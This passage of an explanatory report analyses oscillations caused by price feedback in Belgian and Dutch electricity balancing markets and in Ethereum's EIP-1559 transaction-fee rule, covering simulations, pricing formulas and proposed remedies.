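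The economist Lynne Kiesling took part in the year-long project. Kiesling (2008) cites a New York Times account of 112 homes with digital thermostats and computer controllers on water heaters and clothes dryers, all connected to the internet. Chassin and Kiesling (2008) explain in *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control* that these households took part directly in a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers submit bids. The auction set a new price every five minutes.

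A second trial, in Ohio, used a similar auction. *AEP gridSMART Demonstration Project*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes how households served by the company AEP Ohio adjusted their electricity use to a price that changed every five minutes. PNNL, a US government laboratory, worked on both trials.

In a third project, described in IEEE Electrification Magazine (2016), each location in the network had to forecast its own electricity cost for a series of future intervals and the energy it would exchange with its neighbours. The locations updated these forecasts every five minutes, and the system ran for two years. Such forecasts can reveal a coming peak while there is still time to shift some of the demand.

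These trials show that ordinary appliances can bid every few minutes. They are much weaker evidence that bidding would steady a whole market, because 112 homes are far too few to move a regional wholesale price.

### Bids that move together

Bidding removes the error of guessing demand, but devices can still synchronize. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017) simulated heating and cooling devices that bid for electricity and found several possible causes of synchronization. Two of them, a sharp change in the market price and too little variety among the devices' settings (here, their bids), also affect devices that only react to a price.

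Another cause is a local power line whose limit is too low. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the line can supply only half the air conditioners. The rooms left without cooling get warmer, so their thermostats bid more in later rounds, while those in the cooled rooms bid less. The two halves may then take turns running, and each half becomes more closely synchronized. The auction balances supply and demand in every round, but each round changes the room temperatures, which affect the next round's bids. Roozbehani and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2012 paper, noting that bids from consumers who store electricity or postpone using it would still depend on past prices.

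An operator can deal with these oscillations by planning several rounds at once. In *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Modeling and Analysis of Transactive Energy Coordination*, Nazir and Hiskens (2018) group devices by the price they would accept and whether they are running, then calculate how many will move between groups in each round. The operator uses this forecast to choose a series of actions that avoids future oscillations. This method prevented the oscillations in their simulations.

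Kühnlenz and colleagues tested "exclusive groups", a type of bid that some European electricity exchanges already accept. A retailer submits several alternative demand patterns for the whole day, for example one with the washing done at noon and another with it done at night. The auction selects only one, so the retailer can't buy electricity for the same washing twice. In the simulation, the savings from flexible demand persisted no matter how many customers were flexible. The retailer has to make its customers' devices follow the selected pattern, which in practice may mean controlling them directly.

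## Batteries that react to balancing prices in Belgium and the Netherlands

In the bidding trials, each device reported its planned response to the operator before acting. The grid operators in Belgium and the Netherlands instead publish a price every minute, and firms may react to it without announcing anything. Their reactions affect later prices, which creates a closed loop with a delay of a few minutes. Researchers have simulated how this loop behaves as more batteries join, and measurements from the Dutch grid show swings of about 1 GW.

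### Why an operator invites firms to leave their schedules

Firms that trade on the wholesale market submit a schedule for every quarter of an hour. Afterwards the grid operator, Elia in Belgium or TenneT in the Netherlands, compares the schedule with what each firm supplied or used and settles the difference at the balancing price. Suppose the country as a whole was short of electricity and the price was 200 euros per MWh. A firm that supplied 5 MWh less than scheduled pays 1,000 euros and, under a single price, a firm that supplied 5 MWh more than scheduled receives the same amount.

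The second firm earns money by departing from its schedule in the direction that helps balance the grid, which engineers call passive balancing. The operator's other tool is reserves, which are power stations and batteries with contracts to change their output on request. Reserves give the operator direct control, but they are expensive, and it is hard for small plants to qualify. By contrast, anyone with a flexible machine and an internet connection can react to a published price.

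Belgium came to rely on firms responding to balancing prices partly by accident, according to *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026), written for the Swedish research body Energiforsk. Under the rules before 2012, a firm with a surplus when the system was short received only 92 per cent of the market price for it. These firms therefore returned to their schedules, which made the shortage worse. The grid operator, Elia, then introduced a single price. Greenhouse owners with gas-fired generators began watching Elia's website and adjusting their output, which provided up to 200 MW of unplanned support. Elia later changed its contracts so that large firms could do the same, and started publishing a price every minute.

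Between 2012 and 2024, Belgium's wind and solar capacity grew about 4.5 times while Elia's contracted reserves stayed the same. Tolstrup and colleagues partly credit passive balancing for the steady reserves. Their German example weakens this claim, because Germany formally forbids passive balancing yet halved its reserves while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold. Researchers mostly attribute the German result to better forecasts and to trading that continues until five minutes before delivery. The Belgian figures also come from Elia, which Hebb represented at a symposium in 2017.

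### One overshoot, minute by minute

Suppose thick cloud leaves a country 100 MW short of power for 15 minutes. The operator publishes each minute's price two minutes late, as Elia does. Batteries with a combined power of 250 MW discharge fully when the latest published price is high and charge fully when it is low. When the imbalance is below 25 MW, the price is near normal and the batteries do nothing.

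| Minutes | Latest published price | Batteries | Country is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ordinary, from before the shortage | Idle | 100 MW short |
| 3–4 | High, from minutes 1–2 | Discharge 250 MW | 150 MW over |
| 5–6 | Low, from minutes 3–4 | Charge 250 MW | 350 MW short |
| 7–8 | High, from minutes 5–6 | Discharge 250 MW | 150 MW over |

The last two rows repeat until the cloud passes. Each battery reacts sensibly to a price that was correct two minutes earlier. The second swing is larger than the first because the batteries' charging adds to the original shortage.

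With only 80 MW of batteries, the same rule helps. Discharging reduces the shortage from 100 MW to 20 MW, the price returns to normal, the batteries stop, and the shortage goes back to 100 MW. The shortage alternates between these two levels and never becomes a surplus. Its average over the quarter is 63 MW instead of 100 MW.

The operator also activates reserves to counter each imbalance, but they may respond too late. A reserve that needs five minutes to reach full output is still ramping up when the shortage has turned into a surplus, so it adds to the surplus.

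### Adding batteries to the Belgian grid of 2023

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop with Belgian data from 2023. The simulator repeats four steps every minute.

1. It adds the batteries' output to the imbalance that Elia recorded for that minute.
2. It covers the total with the cheapest reserves, using the bids that firms had actually submitted.
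3. It calculates a price from all the reserves used so far in the quarter-hour.
4. It passes this price to the batteries two minutes later, and they charge, discharge or stay idle.

Each battery can run at full power for two hours and acts when the price crosses an upper or lower threshold. The thresholds are those that would have worked best on 2022 prices, given the owner's attitude to risk. Owners of 20 per cent of the capacity care only about average profit, owners of another 20 per cent mainly want to avoid their worst losses, and the rest are in between. No owner allows for the batteries' effect on the price. The herding in the title comes from the shared price signal, since the batteries have no information about each other.

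Adding 200 MW of batteries made large imbalances rarer and cut balancing costs by about 12.5 per cent. With more capacity than that, costs rose again, and from about 450 MW they were higher than with no added batteries. Bruninx and colleagues attribute the increase to overshoots, which Elia would have had to correct with reserves.

The benefit disappears once the added batteries reach 450 MW, which is less than 5 per cent of Belgium's peak demand of around 10 GW. This figure excludes the firms that were already reacting to prices in 2023, whose behaviour is part of the recorded imbalances, so it is not a limit on all passive balancing in Belgium.

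In the simulation, once there were 100 MW or more of batteries, the most risk-averse owners earned more per megawatt than moderately risk-averse owners. Their thresholds were further from the ordinary price, so they acted only when the system was badly out of balance and an overshoot was less likely. Costs rose much higher when owners who cared only about average profit held most of the capacity.

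### What the quarter-hour average hides

In the example with 250 MW of batteries, the average size of the imbalance over the fifteen minutes, ignoring its direction, is 223 MW. The net average is a shortage of 83 MW, which looks like an improvement on 100 MW only because surpluses and shortages cancel out when averaged.

Bruninx and colleagues also found that adding batteries markedly changed the one-minute imbalances but hardly moved the distribution of the fifteen-minute averages. Firms pay only for their total imbalance over each fifteen minutes, even though the grid operator has to manage the imbalance in every minute.

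The batteries in the example even earn about 830 euros, before losses and wear. They discharge for seven minutes and charge for six, so they finish the quarter-hour with a surplus of about 4.2 MWh. The country was short on average in that period, and the batteries receive 200 euros per MWh.

An owner could exploit this deliberately. In *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025) calculated the most profitable minute-by-minute schedule for a 10 MW battery, assuming perfect foresight. In their schedule for one quarter-hour in March 2023, the battery charged, which helped absorb a small surplus in Belgium, but it discharged at full power in the seventh minute. This forced the operator to use more extreme reserve bids and lowered the price for the whole quarter-hour from −85 to −351 euros per MWh. The owner is paid for charging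 when the price is negative, so the lower price raised the owner's income.

The paper puts the gain at 692.90 euros but seems to have left out the conversion from an hour to a quarter-hour. The battery charged at an average of 2.6 MW, or 0.65 MWh over the quarter, so the gain is about 173 euros. The trick would also fail under the Belgian rule that Bruninx and colleagues describe, because the average imbalance was only 2.66 MW and reserve bids do not set the price for imbalances that small. The example is still good evidence that quarter-hour settlement can reward harmful behaviour within the quarter.

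Batteries can cause large swings even when their owners don't intend to. Tolstrup and colleagues report that batteries can wait until the last minutes of each quarter-hour, when the final price is easier to predict. A battery that discharges 50 MW for three minutes sells as much energy as one that discharges 10 MW for fifteen. If many batteries wait, the grid operator sees little response early in the quarter-hour and a surge at the end.

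### Three ways to calculate the price

In 2025 Elia consulted the industry on new formulas for the balancing price, and Bruninx and colleagues compared two of them with the current one.

Under the current formula, the balancing price for imbalances of up to 25 MW is the midpoint between the cheapest available bid for raising output and the cheapest for lowering it. This gives firms little reason to react. In a shortage of more than 25 MW, the price is the higher of the average price of the automatic reserves, which respond within seconds, and the price of the most expensive manual reserve in use. In a surplus of more than 25 MW, it is the lower of the corresponding prices. If the midpoint is 80 euros and the higher reserve price is 200, the balancing price rises by 120 euros when a shortage grows from 25 to 26 MW.

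The second formula smooths this jump. It is a weighted average of the ordinary and reserve prices, in which the ordinary price has the weight

w = exp(−(I/25)⁴)

where I is the imbalance in megawatts. The weight is 0.66 at 20 MW and 0.13 at 30 MW, so the price in the example rises from about 120 to 185 euros between those two points.

The third formula averages the prices of automatic and manual reserves, weighted by how much of each the operator has used. If the operator has used 90 MW of automatic reserves at 150 euros and 10 MW of manual reserves at 400 euros, the first two formulas give 400 euros for a large shortage, and the third gives 175 euros.

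All three add a surcharge when the imbalance exceeds 150 MW. The surcharge can reach 200 euros per MWh in a severe shortage, but it falls to zero as the price approaches 400 euros. In a surplus it works in the opposite direction.

With few batteries, the first two formulas gave lower costs because their extreme prices activated more batteries when extra response was still useful. From 300 MW upwards, the third gave the lowest costs, probably because its milder prices crossed the batteries' thresholds less often and caused fewer overshoots. The differences were small, and costs changed with battery capacity in much the same way under all three. Smoothing the jump at 25 MW made little difference, since a battery that switches fully on at a certain price does so even if the price rises to that level gradually. Bruninx and colleagues conclude that preventing oscillations within the quarter matters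 more than the choice of formula.

### Profit after the collective benefit has gone

Each battery's profit per megawatt fell steeply as the first 200 MW joined, then more slowly. It was still positive at 450 MW and above, where the batteries made balancing more expensive than without them.

An owner does not take into account the extra reserves that an overshoot requires or the income that other owners lose. At 450 MW, it can make sense for every owner to continue even though the operator would save money if most of them stopped. Pigou's tax is meant to solve this problem.

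The operator's costs include its payments to the batteries' owners, part of which is a transfer rather than a cost to society. Total benefit could therefore remain positive somewhat beyond 450 MW. The profits exclude grid fees and the price of the batteries, so they show that existing owners would keep reacting, but not that anyone would buy a battery for this purpose.

Several simplifications affect the figures. Elia adjusts its automatic reserves every four seconds, whereas the simulator works in whole minutes. The model leaves out the two European platforms through which operators now share reserves. The thresholds never change, so owners cannot learn from losses. A real firm with a large fleet would probably notice that its own batteries were moving the price and hold some back, which would raise the level at which the harm begins. Many small firms using the same software would not have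 this reason to hold back.

### Gigawatt swings on the Dutch grid

TenneT publishes the "balance delta", the reserves it is using to raise output minus those it is using to lower it, along with the reserves' prices. On its *Balance delta* page, TenneT gives new figures once a minute and says a delay of a few minutes is unavoidable. It had made publication faster by March 2022, according to its *Imbalance Pricing System* (2022).

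In a proposal of 26 March 2025, Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, described a morning when the national imbalance swung by about 1 GW between eight and ten o'clock. In the same period, four large customers or producers were switching on and off very quickly. Netbeheer Nederland considered weather an unlikely explanation because the four switched simultaneously.

A longer series shows that the swings continued beyond that morning. The operators compared the imbalance in each minute with the average for its quarter-hour, the same comparison that revealed the hidden swings in the Belgian simulation. The typical difference rose from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024. The swings were large enough to affect the frequency of the whole European grid, and operators in other countries complained.

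The Dutch trade associations for energy companies and storage, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, agreed that there were oscillations of 1 to 1.5 GW within a few minutes, but objected that nobody knew exactly who was causing them. Batteries are probably only part of the cause. The fast switching occurred mainly when prices for lowering output were low, which is when owners of wind and solar farms gain by turning them off. The associations also named both renewable plants and storage as the new, fast-reacting participants.

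### Waiting five minutes instead of two

TenneT lengthened the delay to five minutes at 9 a.m. on 3 December 2024, expecting firms to react less to older information. The trade associations gave this date in their response to the proposal and described the measure as temporary.

At a meeting on 13 February 2025, TenneT said that the swings had become slightly smaller but were still more than it could manage well. Spectral, which sells control software for solar and wind farms, says in *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (October 2025) that the delay was two minutes before the change. It reports that periods needing regulation in both directions rose by 50 per cent despite the longer delay, although a note on its chart describes them as equally common under both delays. The text and the note are hard to reconcile, but neither describes a fall. According to Spectral, TenneT reversed the change and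 began adjusting the algorithm that activates its reserves.

TenneT's slight improvement is weak evidence that the delay worked, because it covers only ten weeks of winter, when solar farms have little output to switch off. Spectral's figures cover a longer period, but the number of fast-reacting plants was growing and TenneT joined a European platform for sharing reserves, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the delay either.

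The earlier example suggests why a longer delay might achieve little. If the delay is five minutes instead of two, the country is 100 MW short for five minutes, then 150 MW over for five, then 350 MW short for five. The imbalance changes direction twice instead of seven times, but the operator still has to regulate both ways within the quarter-hour. As in the model of real-time retail prices, a longer common delay makes the swings last longer but doesn't remove them. It can help only if it also leads firms to react less.

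Energie-Nederland suggested the opposite remedy, which was for TenneT to publish the imbalance immediately so that firms would stop before they overshot. TenneT agreed with this reasoning but feared that some firms would use live information to create imbalances that suited them. Calculations by Karimi Madahi and colleagues give that concern some support.

### A speed limit for fast machines

Netbeheer Nederland's main proposal was to limit how quickly a plant could change its output in reaction to the balance delta. The limit was 20 per cent of the plant's capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for plants above 500 MW. This matches the slowest rate TenneT accepts from its automatic reserves, so the reserves could keep up with the market. A plant could still change its output faster on the operator's instructions or to correct its firm's schedule.

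In the example, the rule lets the 250 MW fleet change its power by at most 50 MW a minute. The country then swings between a shortage of 100 MW and a surplus of 50 MW, instead of between a shortage of 350 MW and a surplus of 150 MW. The batteries still overshoot, but this form of damping reduces the average size of the imbalance from 223 to 50 MW.

The trade associations doubted that the limit would remain effective, because enough additional plants would bring the swings back. In the example, 1,000 MW of batteries under the same limit make the imbalance swing between a 300 MW shortage and a 300 MW surplus. TenneT replied that its reserves could still follow at that speed. The associations also asked how anyone could enforce a rule that depends on why a plant changed its output. Netbeheer Nederland later withdrew the proposal.

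TenneT's change to its reserve algorithm is part of the same package of measures, which included using fewer reserves when the imbalance swings strongly. Netbeheer Nederland also planned to study extra price incentives and a rule that would stop publication during oscillations. In a 2026 draft decision, the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Consument en Markt, approved a change to when the operators publish the list of reserve bids, which firms use to estimate the balancing price.

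In late 2025, Elia was also considering limits on how fast batteries may change their output, according to Tolstrup and colleagues. It planned to publish price forecasts to prevent oscillations, and it planned to take firms' likely reactions into account when deciding how many reserves to use.

### Charging firms in both directions

The Netherlands already had a rule that takes away the reward for overshooting. According to Staatscourant (2022), the official gazette, the price depends on the "regulation state" of each quarter-hour. The state is +1 if TenneT has to raise output and −1 if it has to lower output, and a single price applies in either case. If TenneT has to do both, and the balance delta does not move steadily in one direction, the state is 2 and two prices apply. Firms that are short then pay the high price, set for raising output, and firms with a surplus receive the low price,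 set for lowering it.

This dual pricing reverses the result for the 250 MW fleet. If the two prices are 200 and −50 euros per MWh, the fleet's surplus of 4.2 MWh costs its owners about 210 euros instead of earning them 830.

Karimi Madahi and colleagues found that the rule could influence a well-informed owner. In one Dutch quarter-hour from January 2023, operating the battery steadily would have caused state 2. The most profitable schedule avoided this by leaving the battery idle in the minutes when the country was almost in balance. But that schedule also worsened the imbalance in another minute to get a better price.

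Real owners can't be sure of the state until the quarter-hour is over. Each may expect to help in a simple shortage, then find that the combined response went too far. This may be why the Dutch swings grew even though dual pricing was in force. The share of periods in state 2 reached 75 per cent on extreme days.

Dual pricing nevertheless seems to have made reacting less attractive. Spectral calculated how much solar and wind farm owners could have earned by switching off at the right times if they had perfect forecasts. Between 2023/24 and 2024/25, this amount fell by 53 to 71 per cent for solar farms and by 44 to 63 per cent for wind farms. Simple rules with fixed price thresholds sometimes lost money. Large industrial users also reported reacting less, because the gains no longer justified the effort. By contrast, the simulated Belgian batteries stayed profitable with simple thresholds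 under a single price. Other changes in the market may explain part of the Dutch decline, and Spectral has an interest in showing that simple rules no longer work.

But dual pricing also penalizes firms that have done nothing wrong. A wind farm with an ordinary forecasting error loses money whether it produces too much or too little, and a firm that helped balance the grid early in the quarter-hour is not rewarded for it. If two prices applied all the time, Belgium's problem before 2012 would return. TenneT tries to use a single price as often as possible. Its *Dual pricing for imbalance settlement* (2021) proposed keeping dual pricing only for state 2, and the regulator approved this.

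### Prices that depend on local congestion

A response to balancing prices that helps balance the national grid can still overload a local line. In late 2023 and early 2024, Dutch operators recorded unexpected peaks at several substations, some lasting for hours, with overloads of more than 100 per cent of the rated value. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) names passive balancing as one of three likely causes. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025) discusses the same risk on the low-voltage networks that supply homes.

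Nguyen and colleagues propose removing the reward only where the local network is congested. The local network operator would forecast the next two quarter-hours for each district and warn firms and TenneT of any congestion. A firm in a congested district would no longer receive the attractive price when its deviation helps balance the national grid. The single price would still apply in other districts.

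Suppose the country is short of power and district A is already exporting as much solar power as its substation can carry. A company that manages electric cars there would normally earn money by postponing their charging, but this would push even more power through the substation. The proposed method removes this incentive, while cars in an uncongested district B can still help relieve the shortage. In a simulation of part of the Dutch network, the method reduced the unexpected peaks in congested areas, and other areas could still help.

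The rule considers whether the country has a shortage or a surplus of power, but not which way power is flowing through the full substation. If the country had a surplus, cars charging in district A would lose their reward too, even though they would relieve both the country and the substation. Firms would also have to submit a separate schedule for each district, and the method depends on network operators forecasting congestion correctly half an hour ahead.

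### Whether to publish the price at all

Netbeheer Nederland considered and rejected the idea that the grid operator, TenneT, should stop publishing the balancing price to prevent the swings. Without a published price, TenneT would have to correct every imbalance itself and buy more reserves, which would take flexible plants away from other uses such as relieving congested lines.

Sweden, by contrast, publishes estimated balancing prices up to half an hour after delivery, too late for anyone to react within the same quarter-hour. A government inquiry has proposed publishing market information closer to real time. Tolstrup and colleagues examined the idea during a volatile period for Swedish balancing prices. After the Nordic countries automated their market for manual reserves in March 2025, the standard deviation of these prices rose from 54 to 147 euros per MWh, with extremes of −10,000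 and 5,500.

Their study offers qualified support for publishing the data. They argue that secrecy does not prevent passive balancing, because a single price rewards any firm that can guess the direction of the imbalance. German firms appear to balance passively even though it is prohibited. Without published data, the opportunity goes mainly to large companies with good forecasts, while small ones stay out or guess.

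They also warn that publishing prices frequently favours automated responses and can contribute to overshoots. They think publication works best when firms can trade until shortly before delivery and the price reflects what the local system needs. Sweden currently does not meet the first condition, because trading within its price zones closes an hour before delivery. The second will become harder to meet once Sweden joins the European platforms for sharing reserves, because a price spike may then originate in another country. A Swedish battery that reacts to the spike could worsen the imbalance in Sweden even if it receives the price without delay.

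## Ethereum's automatically adjusted transaction fee

The Dutch grid operators could not identify exactly which plants caused the swings in their network. Such questions are easier to study on Ethereum, a public network of computers that handles payments and runs programs, because anyone can look up every past fee and the traffic that followed it. Since August 2021, a rule called EIP-1559 has adjusted the network's transaction fee every few seconds. Traffic and the fee affect each other, so this is a closed loop.

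### How the rule sets the fee

Ethereum collects transactions into a block every 12 seconds. Every computer that keeps a copy of the network's records repeats the work in each block, so blocks have a maximum size that lets ordinary computers keep up. The unit of work is called gas. A simple payment typically takes 21,000 units, according to *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021).

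Before EIP-1559, users bid for space in a block and paid what they bid. Now everyone in a block pays the same base fee per unit of gas, usually plus a small tip to the block's producer. The network destroys the base fee, so producers gain nothing by driving it up. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) found that the change did not make transactions cheaper, but it did make fees easier to estimate.

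After each block, the base fee b changes according to

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ × (1 + d × (gₜ − T)/T)

where g is the gas used in the block, T is the target and d is the step, set at 0.125. A full block is twice the target, so it raises the fee by 12.5 per cent. An empty block lowers it by 12.5 per cent, and a block exactly at the target leaves it unchanged.

When the rule took effect, the target was 15 million gas and the limit was 30 million. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) reports that the target has since doubled, so *From 60M to 200M*, a September 2026 simulation of Ethereum's next upgrade, starts from a limit of 60 million. The step is still 0.125, according to *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), so full and empty blocks change the fee by the same percentages as in 2021.

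Ethereum's developers choose a quantity, and the fee moves until demand matches that quantity, whereas an externality charge starts from an estimate of the harm.

Users state the highest fee they will pay, and a transaction can wait until the base fee falls to that level. A waiting transaction therefore responds to the base fee much as a battery with a price threshold responds to the electricity price.

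### Identical and varied users

Two hypothetical markets both start with a fee of 9.50. In each, just enough users arrive before each block to fill it, and those who don't get in give up. Every user in the first market values a transaction at 10, while valuations in the second are spread evenly between 5 and 15.

| Block | Fee, identical users | Block is | Fee, varied users | Block is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
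| 1 | 9.50 | Full | 9.50 | 55% full |
| 2 | 10.69 | Empty | 9.62 | 54% full |
| 3 | 9.35 | Full | 9.71 | 53% full |
| 4 | 10.52 | Empty | 9.78 | 52% full |

In the first market, everyone enters at a fee of 9.50, nobody enters at 10.69, and everyone enters again at 9.35. The users herd because they share a signal and a threshold. In the second market, each small rise in the fee deters only a few people, and the fee gradually approaches 10, where the block is half full.

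The alternation in the first market isn't perfectly regular, because a 12.5 per cent rise followed by a 12.5 per cent fall leaves the fee 1.6 per cent lower. After five such pairs the fee is 8.78, and a full block then raises it only to 9.88, so a second full block follows. In the long run about 17 blocks in every 32 are full, and average use is 6 per cent above the target.

For small errors, the effect of varied valuations comes down to the price elasticity of demand near the resting fee. If ε is this elasticity without its minus sign, each block multiplies the error by

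1 − dε

which has the same form as the multiplier for an operator who moves a retail price only part of the way. The error fades if dε is below 2, so at Ethereum's step ε has to be below 16. In the second market ε is 2, and the error shrinks by about a quarter with each block. If valuations were spread over a range narrower than 1.25 around 10, ε would exceed 16 and the fee would not settle.

### Conditions for stability and for chaos

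Before the rule took effect, Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, proved a condition that covers large errors too. With just enough users to fill each block, the fee settles from any starting point if d is no larger than the smallest value of

((b*/b)² − 1) / (1 − 2F(b))

over all fees b other than the resting fee b*. F(b) is the share of users who value a transaction at less than b. When valuations are spread evenly around 10, Ethereum's step meets this condition if the range is at least 1.38 wide, only slightly more than the 1.25 needed for small errors to fade.

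The fee has more trouble settling when demand is heavier. In one of the paper's examples, 3,000 users with valuations between 200 and 230 compete for 1,000 places per block. The target is 500 places, so the fee would be stable at 225. Blocks are full at any fee below 220 and empty at any fee above 230, which leaves a range of only 10 in which they can be partly full. When the fee is near that range, a single full block raises it by at least 25, so it jumps over the whole range.

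Leonardos and colleagues also prove that for any step size there are valuations that make the fee chaotic. Suppose valuations run evenly from 9.9 to 10.1. The fee can then cycle from 8.88, where blocks are full, to 9.99, where they are 56 per cent full, to 10.15, where they are empty, and back to 8.88. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a system of this kind with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other length. It also has uncountably many starting fees whose paths repeatedly come together and move apart, so a tiny error in measuring the fee can ruin a forecast.

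The theorem guarantees only that such starting fees exist, not that a typical one behaves this way. In a later simulation by some of the same researchers, the fee alternated regularly between two values at steps between about 0.1 and 0.3, a range that includes Ethereum's 0.125. Regular alternation disrupts blocks just as much, since they still go from full to almost empty.

The 2021 paper proves that when demand is steady, even a chaotic fee always ends up within 12.5 per cent of its resting level. Block size can swing to extremes while the fee looks fairly stable.

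The paper's simulations suggest that swings also occur because waiting transactions accumulate while the fee is high, then all become eligible at once when it falls, much as postponed electricity use creates a rebound peak. In 720 runs, alternation between full and empty blocks was almost absent when the network discarded every transaction whose maximum fee was below the current fee. It became common even when the network kept only those whose maximum was up to a third too low. However, discarding these transactions removes ones that would otherwise fill blocks when demand is weak.

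### The first weeks on the real network

Reijsbergen and colleagues examined about 115,000 blocks from 5 to 23 August 2021. In one calm stretch of 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency), but blocks ranged from almost empty to full. Over the whole period, 24.4 per cent of blocks were more than 95 per cent full. The average block was 52.3 per cent full, close to the 50 per cent target.

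The paper attributes the swings to the fee rule, particularly the size of its adjustment step. Random timing probably also contributed. At the time, blocks arrived at irregular intervals averaging about 13 seconds, and a block that followed a long gap had more transactions to include. In the paper's simulations, halving the step reduced the share of nearly full blocks only from 23.2 to 18.6 per cent.

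Zhou and colleagues consider Ethereum stable. They cite estimates of ε from transaction records that range from 9.09 to 16.29, with a preferred value of 12.45. The top of that range is slightly above the limit of 16, but the preferred value is safely below it.

A stable fee can still make blocks swing. At an elasticity of 12.45, each block multiplies the error by −0.56, so a disturbance fades but changes direction every time. If demand also varies at random from block to block, the rule multiplies the variance of block sizes by

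2/(2 − dε)

as long as blocks are neither completely full nor empty. This comes to 4.5, so the typical swing is about 2.1 times as large as it would be with a fixed fee. The measured swings are therefore compatible with a stable rule that amplifies ordinary randomness, and they don't establish that the fee was chaotic.

### A step that changes size

A smaller step would make block sizes steadier but slow the response to real changes in demand. On 14 August 2021, a sale of digital collectibles pushed the average price users paid from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. The base fee takes 20 full blocks to rise tenfold, so users outbid one another with tips, and one block's producer earned 45.6 ether instead of the usual 2 or so.

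Reijsbergen and colleagues propose a variable step, based on a method for controlling congestion on the internet. After each block, the step would grow by 0.025 if the last eight blocks were on average less than 25 or more than 75 per cent full. Otherwise it would shrink by 5 per cent, but never below 0.0125.

A run of full blocks means that the fee is too low, so the fee's adjustment step grows. Alternating full and empty blocks mean that the fee is oscillating. They average out to half full, so the step shrinks, reaching a tenth of its original size after about 45 blocks.

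In simulations of the whole period, the variable step reduced the share of nearly full blocks from 23.2 to 4.7 per cent. During the sale of collectibles, the step rose above 0.45, which let the fee catch up quickly. The researchers had to guess the simulated users' valuations because the records contain only successful bids. They also left open whether block producers could manipulate a variable step. Ethereum still uses a fixed step.

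### Why the average stays near the target

In *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) argue that the rule achieves its main aim even if the fee never settles. They prove that average block size ends up between the target and 6.27 per cent above it, as long as there is enough demand.

Let y be a block's deviation from the target, from −1 for an empty block to +1 for a full one. Each block changes the logarithm of the fee by ln(1 + dy). The fee can't rise or fall forever, because at a very high fee nobody enters and at a very low fee everyone does. In the long run these changes must therefore average zero. A fall of 12.5 per cent outweighs a rise of 12.5 per cent, so there has to be somewhat more rising than falling, which puts average use above the target. The excess is largest when every block is either full or empty. The share of full blocks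 is then

ln(1 − d) / (ln(1 − d) − ln(1 + d)) = 53.13 per cent

as in the market with identical users.

In the rule's first days, a researcher named Tefagh told CoinDesk (2021) that people could alternate full and empty blocks and use "much more gas than the target" without raising the fee. People can exceed the target this way, but the bound limits the excess to 6.27 per cent on average. It doesn't rule out the alternation itself. In the discussion thread *EIP-1559*, one participant expected users who could wait to crowd into every other block at a very low base fee, while people in a hurry used the blocks in between.

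On the real network, average use was about 2.9 per cent above the target until September 2022 and about 2.0 per cent above it afterwards. Ethereum changed how it produces blocks that month, and blocks began to arrive at regular intervals. Leonardos and colleagues suggest that this regularity may explain the drop.

These small percentages also indicate how large the swings were. Since ln(1 + dy) is approximately dy − d²y²/2, the average excess is about d/2 times the average of y². An excess of 2.0 per cent implies that y² averaged 0.32, close to the 0.33 it would average if every block size from empty to full were equally likely. Individual block sizes therefore varied widely even when their average was only 2 per cent above target.

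A slightly different rule removes the excess but not the swings. If the rule multiplies the fee by 1.125 after a full block and divides it by 1.125 after an empty one, the two changes cancel exactly. Leonardos and colleagues prove that average use then equals the target. This follows almost entirely from arithmetic, so it would hold with violent swings or with none.

### When a good average is enough

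Whether average gas use matters depends on which resource the fee protects. *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026) distinguishes limits that apply over seconds from limits that apply over months. Some transactions add permanent data that every computer on the network has to store. The disk fills at the same rate whether the additions come evenly or in bursts, so a few overfull blocks hardly matter. If storage grew in proportion to gas use, average use 2 per cent above the target would turn a planned 100 gigabytes a year into 102.

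Processing is different, because a computer can't use the idle time during an empty block to work on the next one. With a limit of 60 million gas, it must be able to process 60 million every 12 seconds, even if the average is 30 million. If it can't keep up, its users see outdated information and wait longer. Zhou and colleagues also describe a security risk. Computers that vote on new blocks must process each block before voting on it, so slow ones may miss the voting deadline, and a block with few votes is easier to overturn.

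*Optimality Despite Chaos* almost completely answers the concern about swings for storage, but it gives little reassurance about processing. A quarter-hour average on the Belgian grid would conceal the same kind of problem. However, Ethereum has a protection that the grid lacks, because no block can exceed the limit however many users respond. Occasional full blocks are part of the design, and the risk is that they occur so often that slower computers never catch up.

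One fee can protect both resources if its rule uses two targets. Berger and colleagues describe such a rule on Robinhood Chain, a smaller network. In their example, the lower target is 10 million gas a second and the higher one is 60 million. Sustained use of 20 million multiplies the fee by about 2.7 in a day, which is fast enough to protect storage. Sustained use of 120 million, which could overload computers, multiplies it by the same amount in 12 seconds.

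They also work out the cheapest way to exceed a long-run limit under a single target, which is to wait until the fee is at its minimum, use exactly the target for as long as possible, and put all the excess into a run of full blocks at the end. Someone who pays as little as possible to break a monthly limit therefore creates the kind of burst that is hardest to process. Ethereum plans to measure growth in stored data separately from other work.

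### Larger blocks and a very low base fee

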